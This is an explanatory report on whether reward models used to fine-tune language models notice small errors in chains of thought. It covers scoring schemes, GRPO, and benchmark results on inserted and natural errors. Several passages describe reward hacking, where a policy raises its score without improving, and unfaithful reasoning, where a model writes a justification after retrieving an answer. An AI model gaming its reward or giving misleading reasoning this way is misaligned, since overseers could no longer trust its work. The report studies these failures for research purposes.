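# Reward models that miss small reasoning errors, and the flawed chains of thought they let through

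## How reward models grade chains of thought during fine-tuning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer, which can run from a few lines of arithmetic to many pages of attempts and corrections. Researchers first obtained these chains by prompting models to break problems into explicit steps, which often led to more right answers. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison of reward schemes for small models doing mathematics, cites earlier findings that a chain can mislead its reader or be logically incoherent.

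Besides prompting a model, developers now fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters after the initial training on text so that it produces good chains of thought more often. Every chain needs a score, and human graders could not supply nearly enough of them, so developers often use a second, learned model called a reward model. A weakness in the reward model can then pass into the model it helps to train. For example, if a chain with one wrong number gets almost the same score as a correct chain, training may do little to remove the mistake.

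### One shopping problem, four chains

A shop sells pens at 3 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars. What do 12 pens and 4 notebooks cost? A model might write any of these chains:

| Chain | Pens | Notebooks | Last step | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 36 + 20 = 56 | Yes |
| Wrong operand | 12 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 36 + 12 = 48 | No |
| Wrong operator | 12 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 36 − 20 = 16 | No |
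| Cancelling slips | 12 × 3 = 34 | 4 × 5 = 22 | 34 + 22 = 56 | Yes |

The wrong-operand chain uses the pen price for the notebooks, but its arithmetic is correct. The wrong-operator chain subtracts where it should add. In the chain with cancelling errors, one product is 2 too low and the other is 2 too high, so the total is still correct. This last chain is a flawed positive, meaning that it has a correct final answer but at least one wrong step.

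Small errors like these have been common. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, classified the errors of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and found that about 75% were mistakes within single steps that looked logically valid, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and omitted terms. Wrong operators were less common. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentage is weak evidence about the best current ones.

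Flawed positives, which reach the right answer through wrong steps, matter partly because people read the steps. A student, for example, needs them to be correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can easily filter out chains with wrong answers but has much more trouble finding bad steps behind right ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes pipelines that collect model-written chains as training data for other models. If a pipeline selects chains by outcome, some of them will be flawed positives, and the next model will train on their wrong steps.

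### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, the model being trained is called the policy. For each problem, the policy defines a probability distribution over chains of thought, and fine-tuning shifts those probabilities. On the pens problem, for example, the policy might produce the correct chain seven times in ten, the wrong-operand chain once in ten, and other chains the rest of the time.

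In each round, the policy generates chains for a batch of problems, and the reward model scores them. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly, making high-scoring chains more likely and low-scoring chains less likely. The updated policy generates new chains in the next round. A run usually lasts thousands or even millions of batches, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This training relies only on the scores and never shows the policy what it should have written.

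In *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write chains of thought towards right answers and towards deliberately wrong ones. They trained a reward model to score the chains with right answers higher, then used its scores to fine-tune the language model. In their example of a bad chain, Sam has 9 dimes and gets 7 more, but the chain subtracts instead of adding and computes 9 − 7 = 2. Because they sorted chains by their answers, they would have counted a chain whose errors cancelled out as a good example.

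On the dataset that Feng and colleagues examined closely, chains that the resulting reward model scored higher were more often correct, but some wrong chains also scored high. Fine-tuning on a plain comparison of answers outperformed fine-tuning on the learned score on six of seven datasets. Feng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the intended task.

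### What produces the score

The simplest scorer is an answer check, a rule that involves no learning. It compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way of combining answer checks with step-level rewards, describes such rewards as reliable and difficult to game so long as the checker is trustworthy. They are also sparse, since a single number for the whole chain doesn't show which steps helped. On the pens problem, an answer check rejects 48 and 16 and accepts both chains that end in 56. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifying reasoning in mathematics and engineering, treats this as a general vulnerability because checking only the result reinforces lucky guesses from flawed logic. Answer checks also can't be used where there is no reference answer.

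An outcome reward model is a learned substitute for that rule. Developers collect chains, label each by whether its final answer was right, and train a model to predict the label. The trained model can then score chains for problems with no known answer. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the training procedure copies the chain's label onto every token (a word or piece of a word), and the model outputs a probability at each token that the chain will end correctly. The labels do not record reasoning errors, so in the chain with cancelling slips, the tokens of "12 × 3 = 34" are all labeled "correct".

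Many developers train on pairs of chains instead, as Feng and colleagues did. The model receives a better chain y⁺ and a worse chain y⁻ for the same problem x, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. For a correct chain and a copy of it with one error, that difference is the score gap, the central quantity in everything that follows. Training on pairs widens the gaps between the kinds of chains that the training set contains. If the set has few pairs that differ by a single digit, nothing in the formula directly calls for a wide gap there.

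A process reward model scores every step. The pens chain would get three scores, one for each product and one for the sum, and a developer can use them separately or combine them by taking the average or the minimum. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that a reward model trained on step labels picked out better solutions than one trained on outcomes. It also argued that the method has a safety benefit, because it trains a model directly towards reasoning that humans endorse.

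Liu and colleagues explain that a step label can record either whether the step is correct or its value, which is the probability that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. Developers estimate value by sampling many continuations and counting how many succeed. A wrong step has a high value if the policy usually goes on to repair it, while a correct step on a hard route may have a low one. *VeriGate* also stresses that a process reward model is itself a learned model, so it can be biased, badly calibrated or open to reward hacking.

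The last kind of scorer is a generative verifier, a language model that writes out its own check before giving a verdict. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as turning evaluation into ordinary text prediction. Given the chain with the cancelling slips, a good verifier would write that 12 × 3 is 36, not 34, and then reject the chain. Instead of a bare yes or no, a developer can use the probability that the verifier assigns to the word "Yes" as the score. Generative verifiers overlap with the other learned types, since the written check may cover a whole chain or one step at a time. They take more compute to run because each score requires generating a passage of text.

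### The objective and the group-relative advantage

Whichever scorer supplies the reward, the standard objective has the same form. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. The expectation E is an average over problems x and the chains y that the policy produces for them. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over chains from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one assigns more probability to chains that the old one rarely produced. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

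The penalty for drifting from the starting policy is there because, as Feng and colleagues note, a policy can otherwise learn to produce complete gibberish that scores well. The penalty offers little protection against minor errors. The starting policy already wrote 4 × 3 for 4 × 5 now and then, so a fine-tuned policy that does the same has not drifted. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

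The optimisation algorithm still has to turn scores into changes of probability. PPO, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues used, compares each reward with a prediction from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an open mathematical model, introduced a cheaper method with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of chains for the same problem, 64 of them in that work, and compares the chains with one another. The advantage of chain i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

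Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Here r is the list of rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the chain more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The main training run in *DeepSeekMath* also included a KL penalty, with β set to 0.04.

Suppose the four chains about pens form one group and an answer check scores them. In table order, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The chain with cancelling slips gets the same advantage as the correct chain. When the reward covers the whole chain, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so this update makes "12 × 3 = 34" more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a step-level version, in which a process reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

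If all the chains in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. Implementations add a small constant to the advantage's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, explains.

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a small score gap can still produce a strong training signal. In a group of two chains, with the correct one scored 0.90 and the wrong-operand one 0.89, the mean is 0.895 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. If the same two chains are in a large group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, because the reward model also responds to length or wording, the gap is only a tenth of a standard deviation, and differences unrelated to the error dominate the update. The effect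 of a gap depends on its size relative to the other variation in the group and on whether it reliably favours the correct chain, so the definition of "near-tie" needs to cover unreliable gaps as well as small ones. Some developers avoid the rescaling. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

### The claim in four premises

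The worry about minor errors, together with the remedy that people most naturally reach for, comes to this:

1. Reward models score chains with minor errors almost as highly as correct chains.
2. Training removes only those faults that the score separates from correct work.
3. The fine-tuned policy therefore goes on producing flawed chains.
4. A stronger reward model widens the score gap and so cures the problem.

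Whether Premise 1 is true has to be measured, and may well depend on the type of scorer. For an answer check, it is false when the check is applied to the 48 or the 16, but true for the cancelling slips, where the gap is exactly zero.

Premises 2 and 3 also look strongest in that extreme case. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine policies, observes that a reward based only on the final answer is the same for every path to that answer. A policy can then maximise its reward by guessing or retrieving the answer and composing a plausible justification afterwards. Flawed chains can therefore survive perfect optimisation, but they may not, because most slips are not cancelled out by another error. A policy that often writes 12 × 3 = 34 will often get the total wrong and lose reward, so pressure on answers should reduce slips in the working even if no scorer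 ever examines a step. Premise 3 depends largely on how far this indirect pressure reduces slips.

A better grader must also be fast enough to use during training. *FAPO* (2025) found that small judge models struggled to detect flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and often focused on trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Stronger judges were more accurate but too slow to score chains during training. *FAPO* therefore trains a compact judge for the task, which suggests that a reward model can be made stronger without making it larger.

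## What counts as a minor error and as an equal score

Testing Premise 1 requires first deciding which errors are minor and when two scores are almost the same. Published grading schemes differ on both.

### Five types of error

Xu and colleagues, who made training pairs by adding errors to single steps of correct solutions, listed five types of small error. Each example below adds an error to part of the pens calculation, 12 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 56. The last column gives each type's share of the errors that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, made on MATH, a set of competition problems.

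| Type | Spoiled line | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 12 × 3 = 34 | The product is 36 | 34% |
| Wrong operand | 4 × 3 = 12 | Notebooks cost 5, not 3 | 28% |
| Omitted term | 12 × 3 + 4 = 40 | The factor 5 is missing | 7% |
| Wrong operator | 36 − 20 = 16 | The costs should add | 1% |
| Wrong order of operations | 12 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 40 × 5 = 200 | The 4 joins the sum too early | 1% |

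The other 29% fell outside the list. GPT-4o sorted the solutions by the first error in each. Xu and colleagues checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 46.

A calculator can detect the error in 12 × 3 = 34 without the problem, but not the errors in 4 × 3 = 12 or 36 − 20 = 16, where the arithmetic is correct but doesn't fit the shop problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. In their scheme, a calculation error is on the right-hand side of an equation, while a wrong operand or operator is on the left. When they had GPT-4 write operator errors, they required the new equation to be arithmetically correct, so a chain that should divide 168 minutes by 3 trips instead contains 168 + 3 = 171. A wrong operand can have several causes, since a model can misread a number in the question, miscopy one from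 an earlier line, or convert an hour into 50 minutes.

These errors are minor because the reasoning around them is correct. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, sort student errors by cause and separate a slip "in an otherwise correct trajectory" from a misconception or a wrongly chosen procedure. But the cause doesn't always show in the text. The 200 in the table, for example, could come from carelessness or from not knowing that multiplication goes first.

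A more usable test is to correct the one faulty number, sign or term, redo the arithmetic that depends on it, and check whether the chain is now right. If it is, the error was minor. In the wrong-operand chain, changing the 3 to a 5 turns 36 + 12 = 48 into 36 + 20 = 56, and no other correction is needed. The last line was wrong only because of the earlier error. The grading instructions in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) put such inherited errors in a separate category, so one slip isn't counted as three.

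Under the repair test, this report counts a wrong operator as a minor error because changing one symbol fixes it, whatever caused it. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) instead classifies a misapplied operation as a false rule, which it groups with missing steps and keeps separate from simple arithmetic mistakes. That classification has some merit, since a model that subtracts one cost from another to find a total may not have understood what a total is.

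### Three measures of size

"Small" can refer to how many tokens an error changes, how far it moves the final answer, or how much of the argument fails, and these measures often give different results.

The wrong-operator chain changes one symbol and the result that follows from it. The answer drops from 56 to 16, though both products are still correct. In the chain with cancelling slips, two of the three steps are false, but the answer doesn't change. In an example from Li and colleagues, a chain about painting a bedroom uses the perimeter formula for the area of a 3-by-7-foot doorway and gets 20 square feet instead of 21. This is a conceptual mistake, and fixing it means replacing the whole expression, yet it only changes the final answer from 560 to 561.

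A minor error can also become a larger one as the chain continues. In one of the real errors that Xu and colleagues reproduce, Qwen2-7B was asked for the maximum of 4(x + 7)(2 − x) and expanded the brackets with all four signs reversed. The resulting curve opens upwards, so it has no maximum. The chain includes a remark about this, but it continues and ends with −81 instead of the correct answer, 81. Fixing the chain would require removing the later discussion of the curve as well as correcting the four signs.

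Proofs have no number to compare, so graders mostly rely on the third measure. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to give 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the middle grade "almost". A grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives 6 points out of 7 for a sound core argument with minor calculation errors or small gaps in logic, but not if the proof of a major component is missing.

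These schemes define a minor error in roughly the same way but penalize it differently. Shao and colleagues deduct half the marks, while the olympiad prompt deducts a seventh. So even for a perfect grader, there is no correct size for the score difference between a sound chain and one with a minor error.

### The score gap and the near-tie

In symbols, with y⁻ now including whatever wrong values follow from the one error, the score gap is

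Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

A score gap of 0.05 means very little by itself, because reward models use different scales. One may give scores between 0 and 1, another between −30 and 10, and multiplying every score by ten multiplies the gap by ten. We therefore have to compare the gap with something else, and there are two natural candidates.

A reward model's own noise affects which scores should count as equal. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, though both answers are right. It gave a wrong answer, Jack Sock, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. If two right answers can differ by 18 points, a gap of 3 points between a right chain of thought and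 a wrong one is poor evidence that the model has detected the error.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance ε and treat any smaller difference as a tie. They then measure two things:

- discriminative ability, the probability that the better of two responses outscores the worse by more than ε;
- specificity, the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

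Raising the tolerance ε improves specificity but harms discriminative ability. Suppose that true quality comes in whole levels, that each level is worth s points, and that noise shifts each score by up to s/2 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. The reward model then always ranks a better response above a worse one, but with ε at zero, two equally good responses almost never tie. If specificity and discriminative ability count equally, the best compromise is to set ε to two thirds of s, which raises specificity to 8/9 but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring levels to 7/9. So even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly may have no tolerance that cleanly separates real differences from noise.

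*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a related test on questions with several right answers. Part of the score depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Suppose three correct solutions of the pens problem, worded differently, score 0.93, 0.90 and 0.84, while the wrong-operand chain scores 0.80. The reward model ranks all three correct chains above the wrong one, but the gap between the wrong chain and the lowest correct one is only 0.04, while differences in wording alone change the score by up to 0.09.

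Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this sort of noise doesn't average out over a long training run, because it is a fixed function of the text. A policy can learn which wordings score well and produce more of them.

Whether two scores count as equal also depends on the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two chains by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores. Suppose a policy starts out writing the correct pens chain seven times as often as the wrong-operand one, and β is 0.04, as in the DeepSeekMath run. A gap of 0.01 then moves the odds from 7 to 1 to about 9 to 1, while a gap of 0.20 moves them to more than 1,000 to 1. If β were 0.001, the gap of 0.01 would move them to more than 150,000 to 1.

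With no penalty, the theoretical optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring chain, however slight its lead. *The Policy Cliff* proves that this makes the best policy unstable when several options score nearly the same, since a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change which one it chooses. Entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out, makes the policy respond smoothly again but lowers the reward somewhat. Real training runs stop well before any such optimum.

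A near-tie is a score gap that is too small or too unreliable to change what training favours. It is too small if exp(Δ/β) is close to 1 or, under GRPO without a penalty, if other score differences in the group are much larger. It is too unreliable if its sign keeps changing across pairs with the same type of error. For example, if the correct chain's lead is normally distributed with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the correct chain scores higher only 54% of the time.

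### Faults of other kinds

Stylistic faults leave the mathematics correct. Yang and Li dropped two classes from the scheme they adapted because those classes described suboptimal but correct answers. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, says the benchmark RM-Bench targets two distinct failures, insensitivity to subtle differences in content and bias towards style. The distinction matters for measurement because, if the flawed chain is also the better formatted one, a wrong ranking doesn't show which failure caused it. The instructions in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* blur the line between style and error, since they tell graders not to penalise valid but long-winded working but also list formatting issues and unclear explanations among the errors.

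Unfaithful reasoning is a separate problem from minor errors, and it is harder to detect because the written steps can all be correct. A model might retrieve the answer 56 from memory and then write out three correct steps that it didn't use to reach that answer. Even a perfect grader of steps would give them full marks. Finding such cases requires evidence about how the model reached its answer.

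A leap reaches an answer without deriving it. *FAPO* includes leaps as well as slips among its flawed positives, and one of its examples contains both. While solving for k, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 24k in an equation that should have had 12k. It tried k = 5 and got 60 instead of the required 0, failed again on another try, and then gave 5 as its final answer, which is correct. The wrong coefficient is a minor error because correcting it to 12k makes k = 5 work. Giving 5 when it did not satisfy the chain's own equation is not a minor error, because changing a single number in that last step would not supply the missing reason.

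### Hard cases

Suppose a chain contains 12 × 3 = 34, then corrects it to 36 on the next line and continues from there. The olympiad grading prompt gives full marks to a complete and correct solution even if it includes earlier, discarded attempts, and this seems right. But a process reward model that looks for the earliest wrong step will still flag the 34. *FAPO* also suggests that heavy reliance on self-correction could count as a flaw once a model can solve the problem directly. That concern is mainly about efficiency, and a developer can penalize length separately. An ideal scorer would give full credit when a chain fixes a slip, but none when it notices the slip and doesn't fix it, as in the chain about k.

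An unsimplified fraction, such as 6/8 for 3/4, is not an error unless the question asked for lowest terms. In that case, the chain of thought violates an instruction, but its reasoning is still sound.

Whether rounding counts as an error depends on the precision the problem needs. Li and colleagues meant each of their spoiled solutions to contain one error, yet one of them includes 188/3 = 62.6, when the quotient is 62.67 to two places. They evidently considered this harmless, and it is harmless for an average walking time. A strict grader would count it as a second error, if only because the line has an equals sign where it needs "approximately". An ideal scorer should accept rounding that cannot affect the answer at the requested precision, and penalise early rounding that changes a later digit that matters.

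The most contentious case is a wrong step that nothing later uses. Suppose the correct pens chain also contains the remark "12 + 4 = 15 items in all". The cost is still 56, and the steps leading to it are sound. Under *FAPO*'s definition, the chain is a flawed positive. A grader who cares only whether the argument supports its conclusion would give it full marks, and the olympiad prompt offers limited guidance because the chain never discards the remark. The better score depends on who will use the chain. Someone choosing among answers can ignore the remark, but a student may believe it, and a model trained on the chain may learn to write similar ones. For fine-tuning, an ideal scorer should probably deduct a little, but less than for an error that the answer depends on.

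## Tests of whether reward models notice small errors

To test whether a reward model notices small errors, researchers compare the scores it gives to sound and flawed chains of thought. They can get flawed chains by inserting errors into correct ones, or by collecting chains in which a model made its own mistakes and asking people to find them.

### Two ways to get a flawed chain

Editing a correct chain gives the score gap directly, and a short program can make the edits. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a study of training on damaged chains, describes one that picks an equation and swaps plus and minus, deletes a term, or replaces an operand with another number from the question. On the pens problem, replacing an operand could turn 4 × 5 into 4 × 3, giving the wrong-operand chain. The program can also draw the new number at random from 1 to 1,000, which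 might produce 4 × 731. A reward model that marks down 4 × 731 could still miss 4 × 3.

Language models can write subtler errors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) prompts a model to insert exactly one plausible slip and change nothing else. In the prompt's sample edit, 2 oranges at 3 dollars each cost 5 dollars. But injected errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, because an editor can put an error anywhere, while real ones probably cluster where a problem is confusing.

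Natural errors avoid this problem but cost much more to label. For the benchmark ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models and had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics find the earliest wrong step, if any, in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. Because the annotators were hesitant about competition problems, Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. On the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions that were kept, compared with 80% of the correct ones. The discarded solutions may therefore include many hard-to-see errors, the kind a reward model is most likely to miss.

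A natural error comes without a corrected copy of the same chain, so it can show whether a grader finds the mistake, but not how much lower the grader scores the flawed chain than a corrected one.

### What edits do to the score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) built PRM-BiasBench by using GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways. They then measured how each solution's score changed. They confirmed automatically that harmless edits had preserved the mathematics and that harmful ones contained the intended fault. They also inspected every pair whose score moved by more than 0.5.

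Tiwari and colleagues tested two open process reward models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Both score each step from 0 to 1. To match how each model was built, they used the lowest step score as the score of a whole chain for Qwen, and the last step's score for Skywork. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

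| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make the steps terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
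| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Rewording barely affects either model, although style looks like a bigger problem in Tiwari and colleagues' own training runs. Wrong numbers have a large effect. With a KL penalty of weight 0.04, even Skywork's average drop of 0.45 would multiply the odds in favour of the correct chain by more than 70,000.

However, the number test changes the question and leaves the chain as it was. In the published example, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back 5 times a week. The edited question has him walking 8 miles each way, 7 times a week, but the chain still starts from 3 + 3 = 6 and would reach 30 miles instead of the correct 112. Nearly every line now conflicts with the question. A single wrong operand would create only one mismatch, so it would probably cause smaller drops than these.

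The false assumptions are also an imperfect stand-in for minor errors. One edited chain includes "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" partway through a remainder calculation. If no later step relies on the assumption, it is like the stray remark about 15 items in the pens chain, and an ideal scorer might deduct only a little for it. Skywork's average drop of 0.15 could then be about right. Its reliability is a bigger concern, because the standard deviation of the score changes is twice the average. If the changes were normally distributed, about three edits in ten would leave the score the same or raise it.

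Qwen also misses some false assumptions completely, despite its larger average score change. Tiwari and colleagues report that its score changes cluster at −1 and near zero. If every change were either −1 or 0, an average of −0.78 would mean that about 22% of the false assumptions did not lower the score.

The paper's text and its table of averages are inconsistent in places. According to the text, Skywork penalises unrelated questions heavily, with most changes around −0.8, while Qwen hardly reacts, but in the table Qwen has the larger drop. A figure caption also describes Qwen as missing false assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with an average of −0.78. The table is probably more accurate because it summarises all the pairs, but the comparison on unrelated questions can't be relied on until someone recomputes it. The caption and the table are consistent on changed numbers, which Qwen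 penalises strongly.

### Missing questions and changed numbers

An earlier paper by Xu, Dong and colleagues, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), found a similar sensitivity to numbers. They sampled 32 chains per question from a small Qwen model and measured how much a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model's score changed, up or down, when they altered the input. Removing the question usually changed the score very little, and pairing the chain with an unrelated question changed it more. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

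A wrong number in the question matters more than having no question at all. Xu, Dong and colleagues favour the explanation that reward models mainly check for consistency. Nothing contradicts 4 × 5 = 20 if the pens question is missing, but if the price of notebooks in the question is 6 dollars, the 5 conflicts with it.

They consider this a serious limitation, since a grader that hardly needs the question can't be judging whether the chain solves it. The worry is fair for wrong operands, many of which can't be detected without the question. But a small change in score when the question is removed doesn't show that the model fails to use the question when it is present, and the effect of changing the numbers shows that the model does use it. A well-written solution also often reveals what the question was, so a good grader could still score it sensibly without seeing the question.

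How much the question matters varies between reward models. Xu, Dong and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of several solutions, and reported the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
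| Solution with an unrelated question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The two columns use solutions from different policies, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The Llama outcome reward model lost more than a quarter of its gain from selection when the question was removed and all of it when given an unrelated question, so "questions matter little" is an overstatement for this model.

These results count against a blanket version of Premise 1, in which reward models grade only fluency. If that were true, changing a 3 to an 8 in the question would not change the score, since the chain would read just as well. But in both studies, changing the numbers moved scores more than any other alteration of the question. So at least some reward models compare the numbers in a chain with those in the problem. A narrower version could still be true, in which reward models notice when a whole chain uses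 the wrong numbers but miss one wrong number in an otherwise faithful chain.

### One swapped operator or corrupted number

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) come closest to testing that narrower claim directly, in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They took GSM8K chains that had reached the right answer and changed an operator or a number in each, leaving the final answer alone, so that each edited chain was a flawed positive. Their reward models score individual tokens, so they could check whether the score fell most sharply at the edit.

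When reward models built from three small language models scored every token, the sharpest fall came within one token of the edit in 48%, 62% and 66% of the chains, compared with about 12% for guessing. A learned reward can therefore react to one wrong symbol where it appears, even when the final answer is right. The paper's headline figure of 86.1% is less impressive because it comes from a version that scores blocks of 15 tokens, for which guessing succeeds 56% of the time.

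This is good evidence that small errors affect the score, but weak evidence of how much. Every chain's score has a sharpest fall somewhere, however small, so a reward model could locate every error and still score flawed and correct chains almost equally. Fanconi and colleagues also trained the reward models partly on deliberately corrupted chains. Most reward models aren't trained this way, and these might have done worse without it. The published figures combine swapped operators with corrupted numbers, so it is unclear which is easier to detect.

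### PRMBench and its nine classes

PRMBench covers a wider range of faults. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, started from PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions with about 800,000 human labels on their steps. They selected solutions that were correct throughout and had GPT-4o put errors into most of them. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine classes:

- redundant steps and circular reasoning;
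- statements that contradict known facts, contradict another step, misapply a rule from another domain, or assert something false with great confidence;
- missing conditions and subtly altered statements that look correct;
- several different correct solutions to one problem, as a check on false alarms.

None of these classes is specifically for wrong operands, wrong operators or arithmetic slips. Such errors could appear among the contradictions or the subtly altered statements, but they have no separate scores.

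Song and colleagues use a single score that combines performance on right and wrong steps. Random guessing gets 50, and human volunteers got 83.8. The two best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, each scored 68.8. The best open process reward model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 68.2. Much of the gap between the Qwen model and the volunteers came from tests of redundancy and circular reasoning. On the four classes of false or contradictory statements, the model scored 73.9 and the volunteers scored 84.3.

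Some other reward models accepted most steps, right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps and rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For a model from the RLHFlow project, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. Premise 1 describes these two models well if acceptance is a fair guide to their scores.

One published example shows how little a reward model's scores can differ between correct and incorrect steps, and how hard it is to insert a natural error. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines. Math-Shepherd-7B, a process reward model trained on estimates of how likely each step is to lead to the right answer, gave the first seven steps, all correct, an average of 81 out of 100. It gave the next six, all labelled wrong, an average of 75. But three of those six steps are true. They correctly state and apply the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem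 needs a product. The next two are plainly false, since they replace the sine of 45 degrees with 1 and get the wrong sum, and Math-Shepherd gave each of them 73.8. It seems to have missed a small error, but the average overstates the failure.

The same chain later includes the line "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A model actually solving the problem would be unlikely to write that, and it hints to any grader that something went wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench's cases and approved more than 92% of the edits, so most are presumably better than this one.

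### Errors that models made themselves

In ProcessBench, a grader must either find the earliest wrong step in a solution or declare the whole solution correct. The problems range from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models and general language models prompted to write a critique. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested newer open models as generative verifiers in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. The first three rows of the table come from Zheng and colleagues, and the last two come from Zhou and colleagues' tests with a basic prompt.

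| Grader | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 32% | 92% | 14% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
| o1-mini | 89% | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 96% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 96% | 54% | 73% |

Math-Shepherd did not necessarily accept the other 68% of flawed GSM8K solutions, because flagging the wrong step also counts as a failure. Even so, the weaker graders were much better at accepting sound work than at finding errors. The table also shows large differences between graders. In 2024, o1-mini already located most of the errors on both sets.

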